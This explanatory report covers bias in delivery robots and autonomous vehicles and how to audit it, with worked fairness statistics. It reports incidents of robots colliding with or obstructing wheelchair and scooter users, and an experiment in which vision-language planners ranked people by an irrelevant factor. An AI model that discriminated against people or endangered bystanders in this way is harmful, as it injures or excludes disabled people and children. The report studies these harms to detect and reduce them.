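# Bias and discrimination by AI in robots, vehicles and other agents that share space with people

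## What unfair treatment by a machine among people means

A robot or self-driving vehicle is biased if it tends to work better for some people than for others, or to treat people differently because of who they are. These machines are agents, meaning they perceive their surroundings, choose an action and carry it out, usually with little human help. Delivery robots, driverless taxis and software assistants that book taxis are all agents. Each contains several AI modules, which are learned components that each do one job, such as finding people in a camera image or choosing a route. Researchers have studied bias in hiring and lending software for longer than bias in machines that share the sidewalk with people. Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues (2022) described their review, *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning*, as the first survey of bias in such machines.

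These machines are no longer rare. By the time Waymo published *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its taxis had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) covered a woman who, while out for a run in Chicago in September 2026, filmed several delivery robots blocking the sidewalk. She was a bystander, meaning someone affected by an agent they never chose to use.

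### One crossing, three people

Suppose a delivery robot is rolling toward a street corner. A man on foot, a girl of about five, and a woman in a powered wheelchair are coming the other way. The woman is heading for the curb cut, the short ramp between sidewalk and road. Before the robot responds to them, data about them passes through its sensors, person detection, prediction and planner.

A driverless car at the same corner goes through much the same stages. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026) names perception, prediction and planning as the systems behind steering, braking and propulsion. In Waymo's more detailed account, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) feed a fast module that outputs the objects around the car. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, helps with rare scenes such as a burning vehicle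 ahead. Another module predicts what other road users will do and plans a path, which a separate layer checks before the car follows it. Waymo's design allows these parts to be trained together, so the stages are less distinct than a list suggests, but the detected objects can still be inspected.

The man is the easiest of the three for sensors to detect. The girl is short enough to be hidden by a parked car, and the seated woman is not much taller. Sensor limits can also surprise makers. In March 2026, a Serve Robotics robot went through the glass of a Chicago bus shelter. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* points to an optical illusion that makes clean glass harder to see than a dirty surface. Hitting glass is not a civil-rights issue, but a similar blind spot could just as well affect a person low to the ground.

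In *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund (DREDF), Moura (2022) worries more about the next stage, where an algorithm has to label some of those sensor readings as a person. A researcher had shown a model pictures of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backward with her feet. The model did not recognise her as a person, and its output was to proceed through the intersection, which would have meant hitting her. Moura calls such evidence anecdotal, and one model's response to one person does not show much. There is broader evidence for the child's difficulty. Londoño and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 leading pedestrian detectors that found higher errors for children.

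Even if the detector finds all three, the robot still has to estimate where each will be in a second or two, and people on wheels do not move like people on foot. In September 2025, a Serve robot in West Hollywood kept swerving into the path of Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy who was riding a mobility scooter. Then it braked and he ran into it. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reports that the company attributed the swerving to its safety system, which predicts pedestrians' intentions so that the robot can yield to them. In this case, it said, the system put the robot in Chaney's way instead. The robot stopped suddenly because its fail-safe activates when it senses a pedestrian very close, and Chaney was accelerating to get round it at that moment.

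Someone on foot might have been able to stop within a step, but that is a guess, and one collision cannot show whether the robot would also have blocked a walking man. Finding out requires a paired test, which repeats the same situation and changes only the person's description or appearance. Tyson (2025), in *DREDF Remarks on Autonomous Vehicle Policy*, mentions modelling and anecdotes of driverless vehicles speeding up for wheelchair users instead of stopping, but gives no figures.

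A robot's planner, the module that chooses actions based on perception and instructions, can treat people differently even when the robot sees them equally well. In an experiment in *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026), vision-language models received the profiles of two recipients and two floor plans, and had to choose who would get a package first. When the profiles included complaint rates, every model kept favouring the same group. The researchers suspect that the models took the complaint rates into account, perhaps inferring what the delivery company would want, although complaints don't directly affect which route is efficient. The experiment tested deliveries rather than right of way, but a planner that can rank recipients by an irrelevant factor could rank pedestrians at a corner the same way.

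Serve Robotics' *Serve robot safety standards* describes expressive eyes that help signal the robot's intent and pivoting wheels that let people see which way it is heading. A blind pedestrian can't see either cue, but Serve Robotics also lists audible cues among its accessibility features. The company sets the robot's braking at roughly 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity, to match pedestrians, bicycles and vehicles. That rate may not suit someone close behind on a mobility scooter, so it deserves a separate test.

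A robot can also treat people unfairly by where it stops. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student in Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a busy avenue when she found a robot sitting motionless on the curb cut she needed. In her account, which the National Center on Disability and Journalism carries, the traffic light turned green while she was still in the road, and she managed to squeeze up onto the sidewalk. A person on foot could have stepped around the robot. The University of Pittsburgh paused the robots after Ackerman and another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, both reported blockages, according to The Spoon's *Starship’s robots pulled from University of Pittsburgh after accessibility incident*.

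### Bias, unfair treatment and discrimination

People use these three terms almost interchangeably for what can go wrong at that corner. A tester has to keep them apart.

In the sense most useful for testing, bias is a measurable, systematic difference in how well a module works for different groups, or in what it does to them. Calling treatment unfair is a judgement that somebody ends up worse off for no good reason. Discrimination is both an everyday word and a legal concept. In law it depends on a protected characteristic, which is a personal trait, such as sex, race, age or disability, that the law restricts as a ground for different treatment. Londoño and colleagues instead include unfairness in their definition of bias and call discrimination its final act or result. But they also write that bias is unfair when there is "no valid reason for different outputs", so one can still measure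 a difference first and argue about the reasons afterwards.

A measured gap between groups is not necessarily unlawful. If a detector misses more children than adults, a discrimination claim may fail even if everybody agrees that the gap is bad, because anti-discrimination law mainly covers certain settings, especially employment, and may not cover a sidewalk. Londoño and colleagues also relay legal scholars' complaint that machine-learning researchers tend to treat discrimination as a matter of wrong outcomes, while under US law it depends on causes and intent.

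Unequal treatment can also be right. A robot that recognises a blind person and gives them more time to pass is openly using a protected characteristic. Londoño and colleagues would call this "explainable discrimination", meaning that it can be justified, not that an engineer can trace how the decision was made. They ask developers for a robust justification, and call discrimination "unexplainable" when nobody can give objective and adequate reasons for it.

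A machine can also disadvantage some people by treating everyone the same, and sidewalk robots are prone to this. Girma (2020), a deafblind lawyer, was walking with her guide dog when a delivery robot stopped about a foot from the dog's nose. She hoped it would identify a pedestrian and move away, but it stayed where it was. The robot would presumably stop for anyone, but a sighted walker can see it and go around.

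The law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is worse treatment because of a protected characteristic, close to what US lawyers call disparate treatment. An obvious example would be a robot that refused to yield to people because they were in wheelchairs. Indirect discrimination (roughly, disparate impact) is a uniform rule or system that puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The rule "wait on the curb cut until the signal changes" doesn't mention disability, but it strands wheelchair users. The maker could argue that the robot has to wait somewhere, but that is a weak justification if the robot could wait a metre to the side.

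Indirect discrimination is likely to be the more common problem in learned systems, since few developers write a protected characteristic into the code. A system can still pick up the characteristic from other data. Londoño and colleagues describe a loan system that never saw applicants' race but learned that people from certain postcodes tended to default, and postcodes can follow racial lines. In their robot example, a navigation model that learns from recordings of how people walk may pick up gender from the tracks alone, even if a human could not tell men from women by the same tracks.

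### Where the bias comes from

Londoño and colleagues list nine sources of bias in robot learning. They acknowledge that several overlap, and in practice the sources often act together. Distinguishing at least five of them is useful because they require different fixes.

Historical bias remains even when measurement is careful, because the data accurately record an unequal past. The survey's example is a package delivery robot that learns from spatial data like those used to predict defendants' future misconduct. The robot might classify some parts of a city as unsafe, and these would tend to be the parts whose residents have already suffered discrimination. Parcels there could conceivably arrive late or not at all.

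Representation bias depends on how developers define and sample the population. In one case from the survey, a rescue robot uses census data after a simulated earthquake to look for people who may need medical help. Age and ethnic groups are not spread evenly across a city, so a route toward the most crowded blocks, for example, would reach some groups sooner than others, and people could die because of the delay.

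Measurement bias occurs when a machine's readings are inaccurate for the people it is used on. For example, a hospital robot that takes blood pressure and temperature may be inaccurate for seriously ill patients if developers tested it mostly on healthy people. This example could also be classed as representation bias. Testing the robot on more seriously ill patients would reveal the fault, but fixing it might require a different instrument.

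Objective bias lies in the goal that designers give a machine or the standard they use to judge it. The survey doesn't use this term and puts its example under "evaluation bias". In that example, a mobile robot had a learned model of social behaviour that divided the space around each person into an interaction zone and a private zone it could not enter. The robot had to find the best route to its destination, and the route that counted as best kept it farther from women than from men. The researchers who examined the case saw no reason that could justify the difference.

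Deployment bias, which Londoño and colleagues call implementation bias, appears when a machine is used in conditions its makers didn't have in mind. Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring fairness in service robotics*, mention American-English robots in a low-income Indian setting, where speech recognition may struggle with local accents. The problem can also grow on its own if a robot keeps learning from whoever uses it most. It will fit those users better and better, while the people it serves badly may give it fewer chances to learn from them.

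All five sources concern data, goals and use. The machine's body is another source. Londoño and colleagues deliberately excluded papers that dealt only with physical attributes such as colour or shape, but Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues treat the body as a main concern. An exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears to walk or lift, may assist men better than women if its designers ignored differences in the breast and pelvis, and retraining cannot change the frame's shape.

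### How this differs from a biased loan or hiring program

Unlike loan applicants, who choose to apply, most people who meet a robot in the street have not chosen to deal with it, and avoiding it may mean avoiding the street. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that a Starship Technologies robot knocked her to the ground in a university parking garage in 2023. She was working there as an attendant, so she probably could not have opted out without leaving her job.

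Her case also shows the second difference, that the harm can be bodily. A broken hip is harder to reverse than a wrongly refused loan, for which a bank can change its decision and pay compensation. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, cites a five-day study on an Arizona campus in 2021 that logged 40 dangerous near-misses between pedestrians and delivery robots and 60 more encounters of moderate risk. The robots were to blame in most cases. Those totals don't show whether the risk fell evenly on everyone who walked or rolled across the campus, which an audit, a planned set of tests for unequal treatment, has to determine.

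Machines that move among people also have very little time for some decisions. A loan officer can set aside a doubtful refusal and review it later. When an object appears from behind a parked car, "milliseconds really matter," Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Serve's remote operators watch its robots and can intervene, but nobody can review a decision made that quickly before it takes effect. Moura concludes that some forms of oversight developed for other algorithms are unsuitable for vehicles, and that preventing bias must take priority over correcting it afterwards.

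Finally, the person may never learn that there was a decision. A rejected job applicant usually knows about the rejection, if not the reason. If a detector picks up the girl at the corner half a second late and the robot narrowly misses her, she walks on and nobody complains, so a maker that relies on complaints will undercount these failures. Chaney did find out which system had failed him, and his video drew more than 26 million views, but according to Disability Scoop it also brought him death threats and accusations that he had staged the collision.

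### Fairness beyond comparing groups

The statistical view of fairness compares how often a machine detects people from different groups, how long it makes them wait, and whom it serves first. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues consider this view necessary but too narrow. For service robots, which do practical tasks for people, they define fairness as a responsible, context-aware approach to design, deployment and use that aims at "preventing harm, reducing systemic and individual inequalities, and upholding individual rights". Besides preventing bias and discrimination, they want clear legal duties, protection of users from exploitation, and transparency with accountability.

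The argument about exploitation comes from consumer law. Buyers can rarely judge what a robot does or how well it works, but sellers can, which makes it easier to sell people a poor machine or get them to accept unfair terms. Owners may also trust a human-like robot more than is good for them. Older people, children and disabled people may be less able to notice or challenge a fault. A care robot could work equally well for every group in a test and still exploit a lonely man, which a comparison of success rates would not detect.

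Accountability means that somebody has to answer for what the robot did. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out that disclosure does not achieve this if there is no procedure for acting on what is disclosed. Accountability is harder with robots because one company may build the body while others supply the speech recognition and navigation over the internet, and each can blame the others.

The wider view is so broad that it gives a tester few grounds for failing a particular robot, whereas a gap between two detection rates can be measured. It also centres on the safety of users, and consumer law protects customers, but Ackerman had not bought anything. Accountability is the more useful part of this view for bystanders like her, and it can take modest forms, such as the accessibility council that Chaney asked Serve to set up. The statistical view would not have helped Ackerman much either,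 because a robot could detect every pedestrian in Pittsburgh equally well and still park on the curb cut.

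## Planning an audit

In a sound audit plan, the tester first lists everyone the machine may affect, then lists its modules and names the harm each could do. The tester next chooses a measure for each harm and sets a pass mark, and only then looks for data. Setting the pass mark early matters because a tester who has already seen the results can easily choose one that the machine meets.

### People, modules and harms

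*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) defines the population to test as the people who will be subject to a model's predictions. For a delivery robot, that means everyone on the sidewalks it uses, including bystanders.

Robot makers have commercial reasons to shorten that list. For *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people who build or study robots. One engineer described a company that ranked tasks by impact and effort. She explained that accessibility ranks lower when impact means the number of people affected.

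Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, offer a usable checklist of modules. They divide a humanoid robot into layers that include sensing, awareness of the situation, planning, prediction of what people will do next, and action. They also warn that one failure often spans several layers, so a tester should run the whole machine as well as its parts. The list of modules can then be combined with the list of groups of people, as Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019) do in *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* when they pair types of AI with types of disability and look for problems in each combination.

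Many entries in such a grid will be guesses until people with the disability see it. Han and colleagues also interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, and ten of them worried about having to leave the sidewalk or change their route to get past a robot. One said that a wheelchair could sink into wet grass. Fourteen reacted badly to a picture of several robots on one sidewalk. Three pointed out that a robot that stops to give way may block the wheelchair's path. These are harms that people expect, so testers can use them to decide where to look, but not to estimate how often the harms occur.

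| Module or decision | A harm to name | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Person detection | The robot drives at a wheelchair user it has not found | People present whom it fails to find |
| Prediction | The robot swerves into the path of a mobility scooter | Error in predicted position, by group |
| Yielding | A car keeps going while someone waits to cross | Needed stops it omits, and needless stops |
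| Waiting place | The robot blocks a curb cut | Blockages, and the time people lose |
| Sharing out help | A rescue robot reaches one group later | People helped, among all or among those in need |

The audit table needs more rows for a planner built on a language model, because the planner may directly discriminate between people. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tests for this in tasks such as rescue, help at home and keeping a distance from people.

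### Three measures and where each fits

Let D = 1 if the machine gives a person the favourable outcome, meaning that it detects them, yields to them or helps them. Let Y = 1 if the person should get that outcome, and let G be the person's group, a or b. With Pr for probability, the three usual measures are:

Demographic parity difference = Pr(D = 1 | G = a) − Pr(D = 1 | G = b)

Equal opportunity difference = Pr(D = 1 | G = a, Y = 1) − Pr(D = 1 | G = b, Y = 1)

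Equalised odds: Pr(D = 1 | G = a, Y = y) = Pr(D = 1 | G = b, Y = y), both for y = 1 and for y = 0

Demographic parity compares how often each group gets an outcome, counting everyone in the group. Equal opportunity compares only the people who should get the outcome, and equalised odds also compares those who should not. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a single figure for equalised odds that averages the sizes of these two gaps. Reporting both gaps is safer, because a 20-point gap in one comparison and none in the other average to 10 points, which understates the larger gap.

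Equal opportunity difference suits detection. Everything a tester marks in a street image is a person, so Y is always 1 and demographic parity gives the same number. The gap in miss rates is also the same size, because the miss rate is 1 minus the rate of correct detection. Li and colleagues left equalised odds, which also compares false alarm rates, out of their tests of pedestrian detectors. They had labelled only pedestrians who were reasonably large and visible, so an apparent false alarm might have been a real person without a label. A false alarm caused by an object, such as a lamp post, also cannot be assigned to an age or gender group.

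The tester must also decide in advance what counts as finding a pedestrian. Li and colleagues counted a pedestrian as found if the detector's box overlapped the correct box by more than 50%. Whether a wheelchair user counts as found could depend on whether the correct box includes the chair.

Equalised odds is the better choice for yielding, because a car should stop for someone waiting to cross and drive on past someone chatting at the curb. Needless stops can also do harm, as when the Serve robot braked in front of Mark Chaney's scooter. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) notes that human drivers' yielding is subject to racial and gender bias, which is good reason to expect gaps between groups.

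The right way to measure fairness in allocating help depends on whether people's needs differ. Two households waiting for similar parcels have equal claims, so demographic parity is a reasonable test of who gets served first. After an earthquake, some people need help far more than others, so the tester should compare groups only among those in need.

### Why the measures can conflict

Suppose a station robot that offers to carry luggage passes 100 older and 100 younger passengers. Fifty of the older passengers and 30 of the younger ones need help, so the groups' base rates of need are 50% and 30%. In both groups, the robot offers help to 80% of those who need it and to 20% of those who don't.

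Older passengers then get 40 + 10 = 50 offers and younger ones get 24 + 14 = 38. Equalised odds holds exactly, while demographic parity fails by 12 percentage points. The robot could close that gap by withdrawing 12 offers from older passengers, but only ten of their offers went to people who did not need help, so at least two people who need help would lose it.

Offers to older passengers are also more reliable, with 40 out of 50 (80%) correct, compared with 24 out of 38 (63%) for younger passengers. If engineers cut the mistaken offers to younger passengers from 14 to 6, 80% of offers would be correct in both groups. But the robot would then offer unneeded help to 20% of the older passengers who need none and under 9% of the younger ones, so it would not satisfy equalised odds.

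Better engineering cannot remove the conflict between fairness criteria. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that calibration, the requirement that a risk score mean the same thing in each group, is compatible with balanced errors only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarizes later results showing that when base rates differ, no two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration can hold together, except in trivial cases such as a robot that offers help to everybody.

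Detection avoids this problem because the base rate is 100% in every group. For other tasks, the tester has to decide which error is worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal rates of missed cases for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal rates of false alarms for a decision to detain someone. By that reasoning, a luggage robot should miss people who need help at the same low rate in every group, and a security robot that reports people to guards should wrongly report people at the same low rate in every group.

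### Fixing the pass mark

Singh and colleagues use a statistical test in which the auditor sets a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap, and assumes that the real gap is no larger unless strong evidence shows otherwise. A machine can therefore pass because the auditor tested too few people. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal audits might swap the two hypotheses, so that the maker has to show that the gap is within tolerance. The swapped version seems better for deployment decisions, because a small sample then makes it harder for the machine to pass.

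Nobody has settled how large the tolerance should be. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) reports that a common practice is to call a system fair if one group's rate of favourable outcomes is more than 0.8 times the other's. This rule works poorly for detectors. If a detector finds 98% of people on foot and 90% of wheelchair users, the ratio is 0.92 and the detector passes, even though it misses wheelchair users five times as often as people on foot.

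Singh and colleagues mention another option, which is to accept whatever unfairness existed before the system was introduced. For yielding, that would make biased human drivers the standard. It is more defensible to limit both the gap in miss rates between groups and the miss rate for the worst-served group. The second limit is needed because a detector that misses every group at the same high rate has no gap.

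### How many people a test needs

In EuroCity-Night, a set of night-time street images, Li and colleagues labelled 68 children. If a detector misses half of them, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 68) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points, so the true miss rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 38% and 62%. That is enough to expose a huge gap and useless for a moderate one.

Comparing two groups takes more people. Suppose that a detector really misses 20% of people on foot and 25% of wheelchair users. Singh and colleagues' formula, with equal groups and zero tolerance, gives the number needed in each group:

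n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With a tolerance of 2 points, only 3 points of the gap count as excess, and the requirement rises to about 3,000 per group. Equal opportunity tests of help also need larger samples, because they compare only people who need help. If 30% of each group need help, the requirement rises from 1,090 to about 3,600 per group.

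Ordinary driving data contain few wheelchair users. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) labelled more than 90,000 people in six widely used image collections. On average, less than 1% were wheelchair users. Even at 1%, a tester would have to label about 110,000 people to find 1,100 wheelchair users.

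People on foot are easy to find, but adding more of them helps only up to a point. Even with an unlimited number, detecting a 5-point gap requires about 590 wheelchair users. With only 100 wheelchair users, the gap must be at least roughly 13 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Specialised datasets include more people who use mobility aids, but they have gaps of their own. The Mobility Aid dataset contains 17,079 images with 6,458 wheelchair users, according to *An In-Depth Analysis of Data Reduction Methods for Sustainable Deep Learning* (2024). However, its scenes are all indoors, in places such as hospitals, according to *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025). The effective sample is also much smaller than the count if the same few people recur in many images. *PMMA* (2026) presents an outdoor dataset of people with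 wheelchairs, walkers and canes, and its creators knew of no earlier public dataset of this kind that supported both detection and tracking.

### Combined groups and many comparisons

Testing one trait at a time can hide a fault completely. For example, a detector might be tested on equal numbers of older women, older men, younger women and younger men, and miss 20% of the older women and younger men but 10% of the other two groups. The miss rate would then be 15% for women, men, older people and younger people. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" and found similar violations when standard machine-learning methods were run on real datasets.

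The remedy is to test combinations of characteristics, which requires much more data. Three age bands, two genders, two skin-tone groups and two disability groups (disabled or not) make 24 combinations, or about 26,000 people at 1,090 each. If wheelchair users were 1% of the people in street images and one in four of them were an older woman, finding 1,100 older women in wheelchairs would mean labelling about 440,000 people. Some datasets can't be searched for such combinations. The dataset in *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) has 942 labelled instances of people with visible disability aids and 815 of elderly people without a disability, so the label for an older woman with a walker records her disability but not her age.

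Medicine has the same difficulty despite its large records. In the clinical benchmark in *KAISEN* (2026), the median subgroup had 308 patients and the smallest combined group had 30, but detecting a 5-point equal opportunity difference takes roughly 8,000. According to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), results for a group of only a few people may never be conclusive, however large the gap looks.

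*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy and Dudík, 2024) offers a partial solution by fitting one statistical model to all the groups, so that results for women, older people and disabled people all inform the estimate for older disabled women. The resulting estimates were considerably more accurate than estimates made separately for each group, especially for small groups. But the method works best when groups resemble each other, and it could still miss a fault that affects only one combination of characteristics. For groups that such a fault might affect, testers may do better to invite people to a closed course and repeat each situation many times, reporting the results as case evidence if there are only a few participants.

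Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. If 24 independent tests each have a 5% chance of flagging a fair machine, the chance that at least one does is 71%. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so with 24 tests each group needs a p-value below about 0.2%. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the machine were fair.) *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) recommends this correction for separate groups and says that overlapping ones require more care. The correction still keeps the overall risk of a false alarm to at most 5% when groups overlap, but it is stricter than necessary. It also requires a larger sample. With 24 tests, the number of people needed per group rises from 1,090 to about 2,140.

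The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is gentler. It limits the expected share of false flags among all the flags raised. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out the steps for subgroup audits:

1. Sort the p-values of the m groups from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest position k at which the p-value is no more than k/m × 5%.
3. Flag that group and every group before it.

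For example, five groups might have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.027, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags the first three groups, whereas Bonferroni would flag only the first. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) shows that, in large samples, the procedure also works for overlapping groups if the outcome is binary, such as found or missed, so it suits detection well. Where a missed fault could injure someone, a few false flags are acceptable because the tester can check each with fresh data.

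### Deciding who belongs to which group

Camera-based detectors respond to appearance, so labels based on how people look to others usually suit detection tests. Self-reports are better for disabilities that aren't visible, for speech recognition, and for learning how people felt they were treated.

Annotators often disagree about appearance. Cohen's kappa measures how far two of them agree beyond chance:

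κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Fernández Llorca and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a version for several annotators. Their five annotators agreed on age 94.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.42 because nearly everyone in the images was an adult, and chance would have produced 90.9% agreement. Kappa was 0.62 for gender and 0.49 for skin tone.

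Li and colleagues' two annotators agreed much more, scoring between 0.80 and 0.93 for gender and age. They chose between two labels per trait, whereas much of the disagreement among the five annotators arose when some answered "unknown" and others chose a label. Forcing a choice raises agreement but doesn't necessarily make the labels more accurate. Wrong labels matter because they make real gaps look smaller. If one person in ten in each of two equal groups has the wrong label, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.

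Both teams labelled gender as male or female from appearance. Fernández Llorca and colleagues acknowledge that this may not match how people identify. A test with only two labels also cannot measure results for people whose appearance fits neither. Fernández Llorca's team did not separately label older people, who were too hard to tell from younger adults. *FACET* (2023), a benchmark for computer vision, includes an option outside the gender binary and a group for people who look over 65.

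There are competing scales for measuring skin tone. The Fitzpatrick scale has six types and began as a guide to sunburn risk. *FACET* rejects it partly because it distinguishes poorly among darker tones. The Monk scale has ten tones, and *FACET*'s annotators could choose several for one person, since lighting changes how skin looks. Annotators agree exactly less often on finer scales. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), they chose the same Monk tone 38.8% of the time and came within one tone 88% of the time. For most audits, it therefore makes sense to group neighbouring tones and run one comparison without the borderline cases to see if the result holds.

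People with equally light skin can rate their own skin tone differently. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024), white participants rated their skin as lighter, on all three scales, than participants of other races with the same measured lightness rated theirs. Experts can also differ in what they judge. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), photographers tended to rate the skin in the picture, while some dermatologists tried to work out the tone under the clothing. A detector receives only the picture, so the photographers' approach suits this kind of audit. Neither approach records race, which needs a separate question.

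### Privacy against evidence

An audit needs these labels to calculate gaps between groups, but they can also expose the people they describe. For example, "woman, over 65, powered wheelchair", together with a street and a time, may identify one resident. People in the smallest combined groups are the easiest to identify, and those are the groups an audit most needs to examine.

Every way of protecting people means losing some evidence. The Mobility Aid dataset protects privacy by using depth images, which record distance. These can show a wheelchair but not skin tone, so they cannot replace camera images in every test. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a test of language models for harms to disabled people, protects its annotators by withholding their individual judgements, so outsiders cannot reanalyse the disagreements.

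Paying volunteers makes consent clearer but attracts impostors. *Passable for Whom?* (Maia, Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of people who use mobility aids, from which organisers had to remove 5,239 fraudulent sign-ups. Recruitment through disability organisations took two months. Stricter checks would probably require volunteers to disclose more private information to prove their disability. If the law allows the labels to be collected, a workable compromise is for a trusted outside body to hold them and give the maker only the rates for each group.

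### Who chooses the tests

Disabled people have helped to decide what counts as harm, though more often for software than for robots. For *DisaBench*, Kim and colleagues held five workshops with more than 100 disabled people. Disabled contributors could then effectively veto a listed harm if the people it would affect did not find it meaningful, even if it was easy to measure. They also helped to add harms that standard safety tests leave out, such as pity.

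Annotators with relevant experience still disagreed. Four people with disabilities judged the models' answers, two to each answer, and their average kappa (a measure of agreement) was 0.31 overall and 0.09 for pity. Some of the disagreement may be noise, but Kim and colleagues attribute much of it to real differences in experience. Each annotator gave the highest harm ratings to categories close to their own disability.

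Maia and colleagues also found this variety in a survey that asked 135 people who use canes, walkers, wheelchairs or scooters whether they could get past the barriers in the same 50 street scenes. When each scene was analysed separately for each kind of aid, at least 80% of users agreed in only 36 of 260 cases. A single wheelchair user on an advisory panel therefore can't represent the rest. A small study can also miss people who would have problems. The median accessibility study at two leading conferences has 13 participants, and if a robot's behaviour troubles one wheelchair user in ten, there is a 25% chance that a group of 13 wheelchair users will include none of those affected.

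If non-experts choose only which harms to audit, experts still choose the measures and pass marks. Luo and colleagues tested letting non-experts choose these too. In sessions of about 95 minutes, 18 people with no AI training described fairness in their own words, turned the description into a formula and set a threshold, with help from a researcher and software that showed how a model scored. Their criteria were diverse, with some about outcomes and others about which facts a system should use.

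The study concerned credit ratings, and participants could examine a table of applicants. An audit of a sidewalk robot has no such table, but wheelchair users could watch recorded encounters with the robot and decide how long it may block a curb cut before it fails the audit. They should be paid for this work, as *Misfitting With AI* (2024) proposes for audits in which blind people report AI errors. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) recommends that developers document whether disabled people took part in data collection, design and testing, so that others can judge the result.

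## Testing whether a machine detects and understands everyone equally

Most of what a robot does to people depends on whether it has detected them, so the detector is usually the first module to test. A pedestrian detector takes a camera image and outputs rectangles, called bounding boxes, around the people it finds, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Annotators draw boxes around the people in the same image, and the tester compares the two sets.

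### How to score a detector

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

Under the usual rule, the detector has found a person if IoU exceeds 50%. Everyone else counts toward its miss rate.

Suppose an annotator draws a box 50 pixels wide and 150 tall around a standing man, and the detector's box covers only the top 100 pixels of that box. IoU is 5,000 / 7,500, or 67%, so he counts as found. Suppose also that the annotator's box around a woman in a wheelchair includes the chair and measures 100 by 130 pixels, while the detector's box covers only the woman and measures 50 by 120. IoU is 6,000 / 13,000, or 46%, so she counts as missed even though the detector has put a box on her. Such failures are worth checking by eye before reporting them as misses.

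The confidence threshold can matter even more. Engineers set the machine to ignore detections that score below this threshold so that it doesn't brake for shadows. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues ran eight detectors on the same street images at four thresholds. Cascade R-CNN missed 1.2% of pedestrians when every detection counted and 10.8% when only those scoring at least 0.75 counted. The same change raised YOLOv12-X's miss rate from 5.5% to 51.3%. A miss rate therefore means little without its threshold, and an audit should use the threshold that the machine will use on the street.

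### Children and adults

*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets: CityPersons, EuroCity-Day, EuroCity-Night and BDD100K, an American driving dataset. Four of the detectors detect many kinds of object, and four detect only pedestrians. The team labelled 20,115 people as children or adults and 16,070 as male or female, and took skin-tone labels for 3,513 people from earlier work. It labelled age and gender only in images where people were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them, so these people were fairly easy to detect.

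| Group | Average miss rate, all images | By day | By night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.75% | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Children | 43.89% | 41.25% | 63.20% |
| Men | 20.32% | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Women | 21.52% | 17.32% | 36.57% |
| Lighter skin | 30.15% | 27.31% | 47.17% |
| Darker skin | 29.71% | 27.16% | 44.01% |

The 20-point gap between children and adults is by far the largest. All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults, and so did 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Li and colleagues also randomly reduced the adults to a fifth of their original number, and the gap remained. This rules out the larger number of adults in the test set as the cause, but it can't show whether the detectors were trained on too few children.

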